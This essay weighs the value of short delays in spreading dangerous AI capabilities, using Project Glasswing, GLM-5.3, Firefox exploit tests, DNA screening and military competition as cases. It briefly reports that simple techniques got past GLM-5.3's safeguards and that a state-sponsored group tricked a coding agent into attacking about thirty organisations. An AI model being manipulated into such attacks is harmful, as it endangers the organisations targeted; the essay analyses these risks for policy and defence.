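Toner accepts that misuse of AI could be catastrophic but thinks it is a mistake to try to indefinitely prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. The cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, so a lasting ban would have to cover more and more people and smaller and smaller computers. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until officials had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium. She favours short delays, and better forecasts of dangerous abilities so that people can start preparing sooner.

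### A simple model

Suppose that once attackers have a capability, the damage they do each month is proportional to the share of weaknesses that defenders haven't yet fixed. Suppose also that defenders start work when the capability first appears and fix half of the remaining weaknesses every H months. If a control delays the attackers by D months, then

share of total damage prevented = 1 − 2^(−D/H)

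In one hypothetical case, a browser maker with paid staff and automatic updates fixes half of its remaining flaws every month. In another, a country's water companies have to replace old control equipment and need three years to deal with half of their weaknesses.

| Delay | Damage prevented, browser maker | Damage prevented, water companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 88 percent | 6 percent |
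| 6 months | 98 percent | 11 percent |
| 12 months | Almost 100 percent | 21 percent |

If attacks on completely unprotected systems do one unit of damage a month, a six-month delay prevents about 1.4 units of damage to the browser maker and 5.7 to the water companies, which would otherwise have been exposed for nearly all of that time. But even with the delay, the water companies face 46 units of damage, while the browser maker faces almost none.

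The result depends on defenders starting early. If they wait until attackers have the capability, the delay postpones the damage without preventing any of it. The model also overstates what defenders gain, because an attacker may need only one of the flaws that remain and programmers keep adding new ones.

### The defenders' head start in 2026

Something close to a real test of such a delay began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners in Project Glasswing and withheld it from the public. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access. In late September Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques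 got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Counting to the end of Z.ai's two-week hold, the defenders' head start lasted a little under five months.

No export rule created it. Anthropic decided to restrict the model, and the head start lasted until another developer caught up.

Some of the partners used the time well. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". The security specialist Bruce Schneier agreed, provided companies can write fixes and get them to users quickly (Schneier 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*).

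Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. By October the company's count had grown to at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic took these figures from a survey that only some partners answered, and thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The company has an obvious interest in reporting a large number, and the flaws remain until someone fixes them.

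Progress is easier to check in open-source software because Anthropic scans the code itself and publishes its totals. The table combines Anthropic's May report, the figures that the security mailing list Openwall (2026) copied from Anthropic's dashboard that month, and the figures Anthropic (2026) gave in November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
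| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Repairs are limited by how fast people can check flaws and write fixes. By November, outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94 percent of those as real. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write fixes. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of a tool that uses a weaker, publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws.

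Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in early September, shortly after GLM-5.3's weights came out (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The total rose by 208 over the next eight weeks. At that pace, patching half of the November list would take more than a decade. This estimate exaggerates the danger, because the list includes minor flaws and duplicates, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Still, the patching speed of much open-source software seems closer to that of the water companies than to that of the browser maker.

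Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, is much more critical. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 15 new fixes since September, but it uses Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, which lists far fewer fixes than the dashboard. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the criticism against Anthropic's data and found it partly right and partly based on a misreading. It also notes that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

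Garrity's data on severity are harder to dismiss. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. VulnCheck also found that attackers had used just two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That could mean that defenders fixed the others in time or that attackers had little use for them, and the count alone can't settle which. Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking people to trust it while withholding the details.

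### Attacks built from published fixes

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers for a short time. Firefox is open source, so its developers' fixes often become public before users receive them. The time in between is called the patch gap. It used to be fairly safe because an expert needed a long time to turn a fix into an attack.

In June Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that one person could now do this for a month's worth of fixes in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. The model was still restricted at the time.

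By autumn, a model that anyone can download could also turn public security fixes into working attacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's tests of GLM-5.3 on the six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The model produced a working attack on every version, using only information that was public when that version came out. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

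An attacker starting from nothing would pay more than $1,000, since the whole Firefox project cost Epoch over $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about the same spending, but Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They told Mozilla about a previously unknown flaw that the latest attacks used, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

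The ability thus went from a restricted model to a public one in three or four months. Mozilla adapted. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Firefox has had a faster release cycle since September. Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week, but a week is still too long if an attack takes less than two days to build. Epoch's researchers recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. A company can adopt that policy within a few months, so even a short delay is useful here if the company acts on the warning.

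One round of repairs won't be enough either. In November OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes to Mozilla, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mozilla had already spent months searching with another company's best model. Each more capable model starts a new buffer, and defenders who haven't finished the repairs from the last one fall further behind.

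### Biology and checks at the point of use

Defences against a pandemic take even longer to build than old software takes to repair. Toner's examples include stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and a universal flu vaccine, which scientists have sought for decades. Even the COVID-19 vaccines, the fastest ever developed, took most of a year. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help. If defence depended only on vaccines and stockpiles, a few months' delay would prevent little of the eventual damage, although each month without a catastrophic attack would be worth a great deal.

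However, to make a virus from a dangerous genetic sequence, someone still needs the DNA, which most people would order from a company that makes it, and then has to do difficult laboratory work. These companies can help stop this through DNA synthesis screening, in which they compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Toner cites the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

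Screening applies to the order itself, so it works whichever model the customer consulted, including one whose weights have been published. If it stopped nine out of ten dangerous orders, it would prevent 90 percent of the damage from that route whenever the capability spread, compared with 11 percent for a six-month delay in the water companies' case. The real figure depends on the least careful supplier, because attackers will try to buy there. A government could use a buffer to bring such suppliers under the same rules, which is much quicker than developing a vaccine.

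An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but that the controls have been somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. DNA is far easier to get, but someone still has to make and deliver it, whereas a model running on its owner's computer involves no such transaction. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that officials can no longer detect misuse or verify who is using such a model, so safeguards copied from nuclear treaties are no longer sufficient.

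Computer security also has checks at the point of use. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after an attacker took over a customer's email account. Most measures don't require a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run attacks seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Requiring a second proof of identity at login helps against attackers whatever model they use, and an organisation can introduce it during a short delay.

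### Whether a lead compounds

Neither the simple model nor Toner's argument covers a government trying to stay ahead of a rival power, because such a government has no fixed list of weaknesses to repair. Toner explicitly exempts policies aimed at the frontier, such as chip controls meant to limit who can train the best models. The value of a few months then depends on whether the government can turn them into a lasting advantage.

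The main reason to think a delay of a few months can matter is that AI speeds up AI research. Suppose it doubles the pace of research every year, first for the leader and six months later for the follower. The follower stays six months behind, but the gap in ability grows. Measured in months of progress at today's pace, the gap is about five now and about 20 in two years, because the leader will then get four times as much done in six months. The lag may also lengthen if the leader keeps its best research models to itself.

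If AI progress keeps accelerating, a delay of the same length will become more valuable each year. A control that adds two months to a rival's lag today might, in two years, add the equivalent of eight months of progress at today's pace. But the acceleration could slow, because research also needs chips for experiments and discoveries may get harder as the easy ones run out. In hacking, where outsiders can compare models, GLM-5.3 got most of the way to Mythos Preview's level in about four months, so a lead was not yet impossible to close as of August.

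An army also has to turn a better model into a military advantage. In *The Asymmetry of Adaptation*, Berger quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre's view that the winners of past revolutions in warfare were those who found the best uses for a new technology, not always those who invented it. An army that takes five years to buy equipment and train people to use it gains little from software that is six months newer. A less advanced rival that adopts new tools faster could gain the advantage.

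A short lead is probably worth most in spying, because an intelligence agency can use a better hacking model almost immediately, and the secrets it steals remain useful after the other side catches up. But a rival may be able to use the leader's own model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Although the model's weights stayed in America, the group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations and had it do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

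### Complacency and rival suppliers

Some critics think denying others access to AI draws attention away from defence. Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that AI resembles malicious software more than uranium, and that policy should concentrate on protecting and monitoring the systems where people use AI. The article is mainly about chip controls, and warns that relying on them too much could weaken national security and American companies.

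The timing of some reforms in 2026 gives some support to the worry about complacency. Firefox's faster release cycle began in September, after GLM-5.3's weights were released. Software researchers usually wait up to 90 days before publishing an unfixed flaw, which is more than half of the head start that defenders had. Anthropic plans a 30-day period for serious flaws, but only from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). However, these changes might have come later without the warning from a restricted model. Mozilla's work in April was not complacent, and large organisations are often slow to change their routines even when they take a danger seriously.

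The other common objection is that buyers who cannot get something from America will get it from China. Toner told 80,000 Hours that, for chips, this objection had little to do with what China could supply. She was discussing a reported deal to send hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates, which Chinese factories could not have matched. The objection is much stronger for weights, because a company that cannot use an American model can download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 the same day. If one of those models is good enough for its purpose, being denied the American model causes almost no delay.

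A refusal can also use up the time it was meant to give defenders. The simple model assumes that defenders can use the capability and start fixing weaknesses when it first appears. The June order took Anthropic's newest models away from defenders in allied countries as well as from potential attackers. A German hospital still benefits when Mozilla or Microsoft fixes a flaw in software it uses, but it cannot search its own systems with a comparable model until it is allowed to use one or someone publishes the weights. If the weights are published, attackers get the model on the same day as the hospital.
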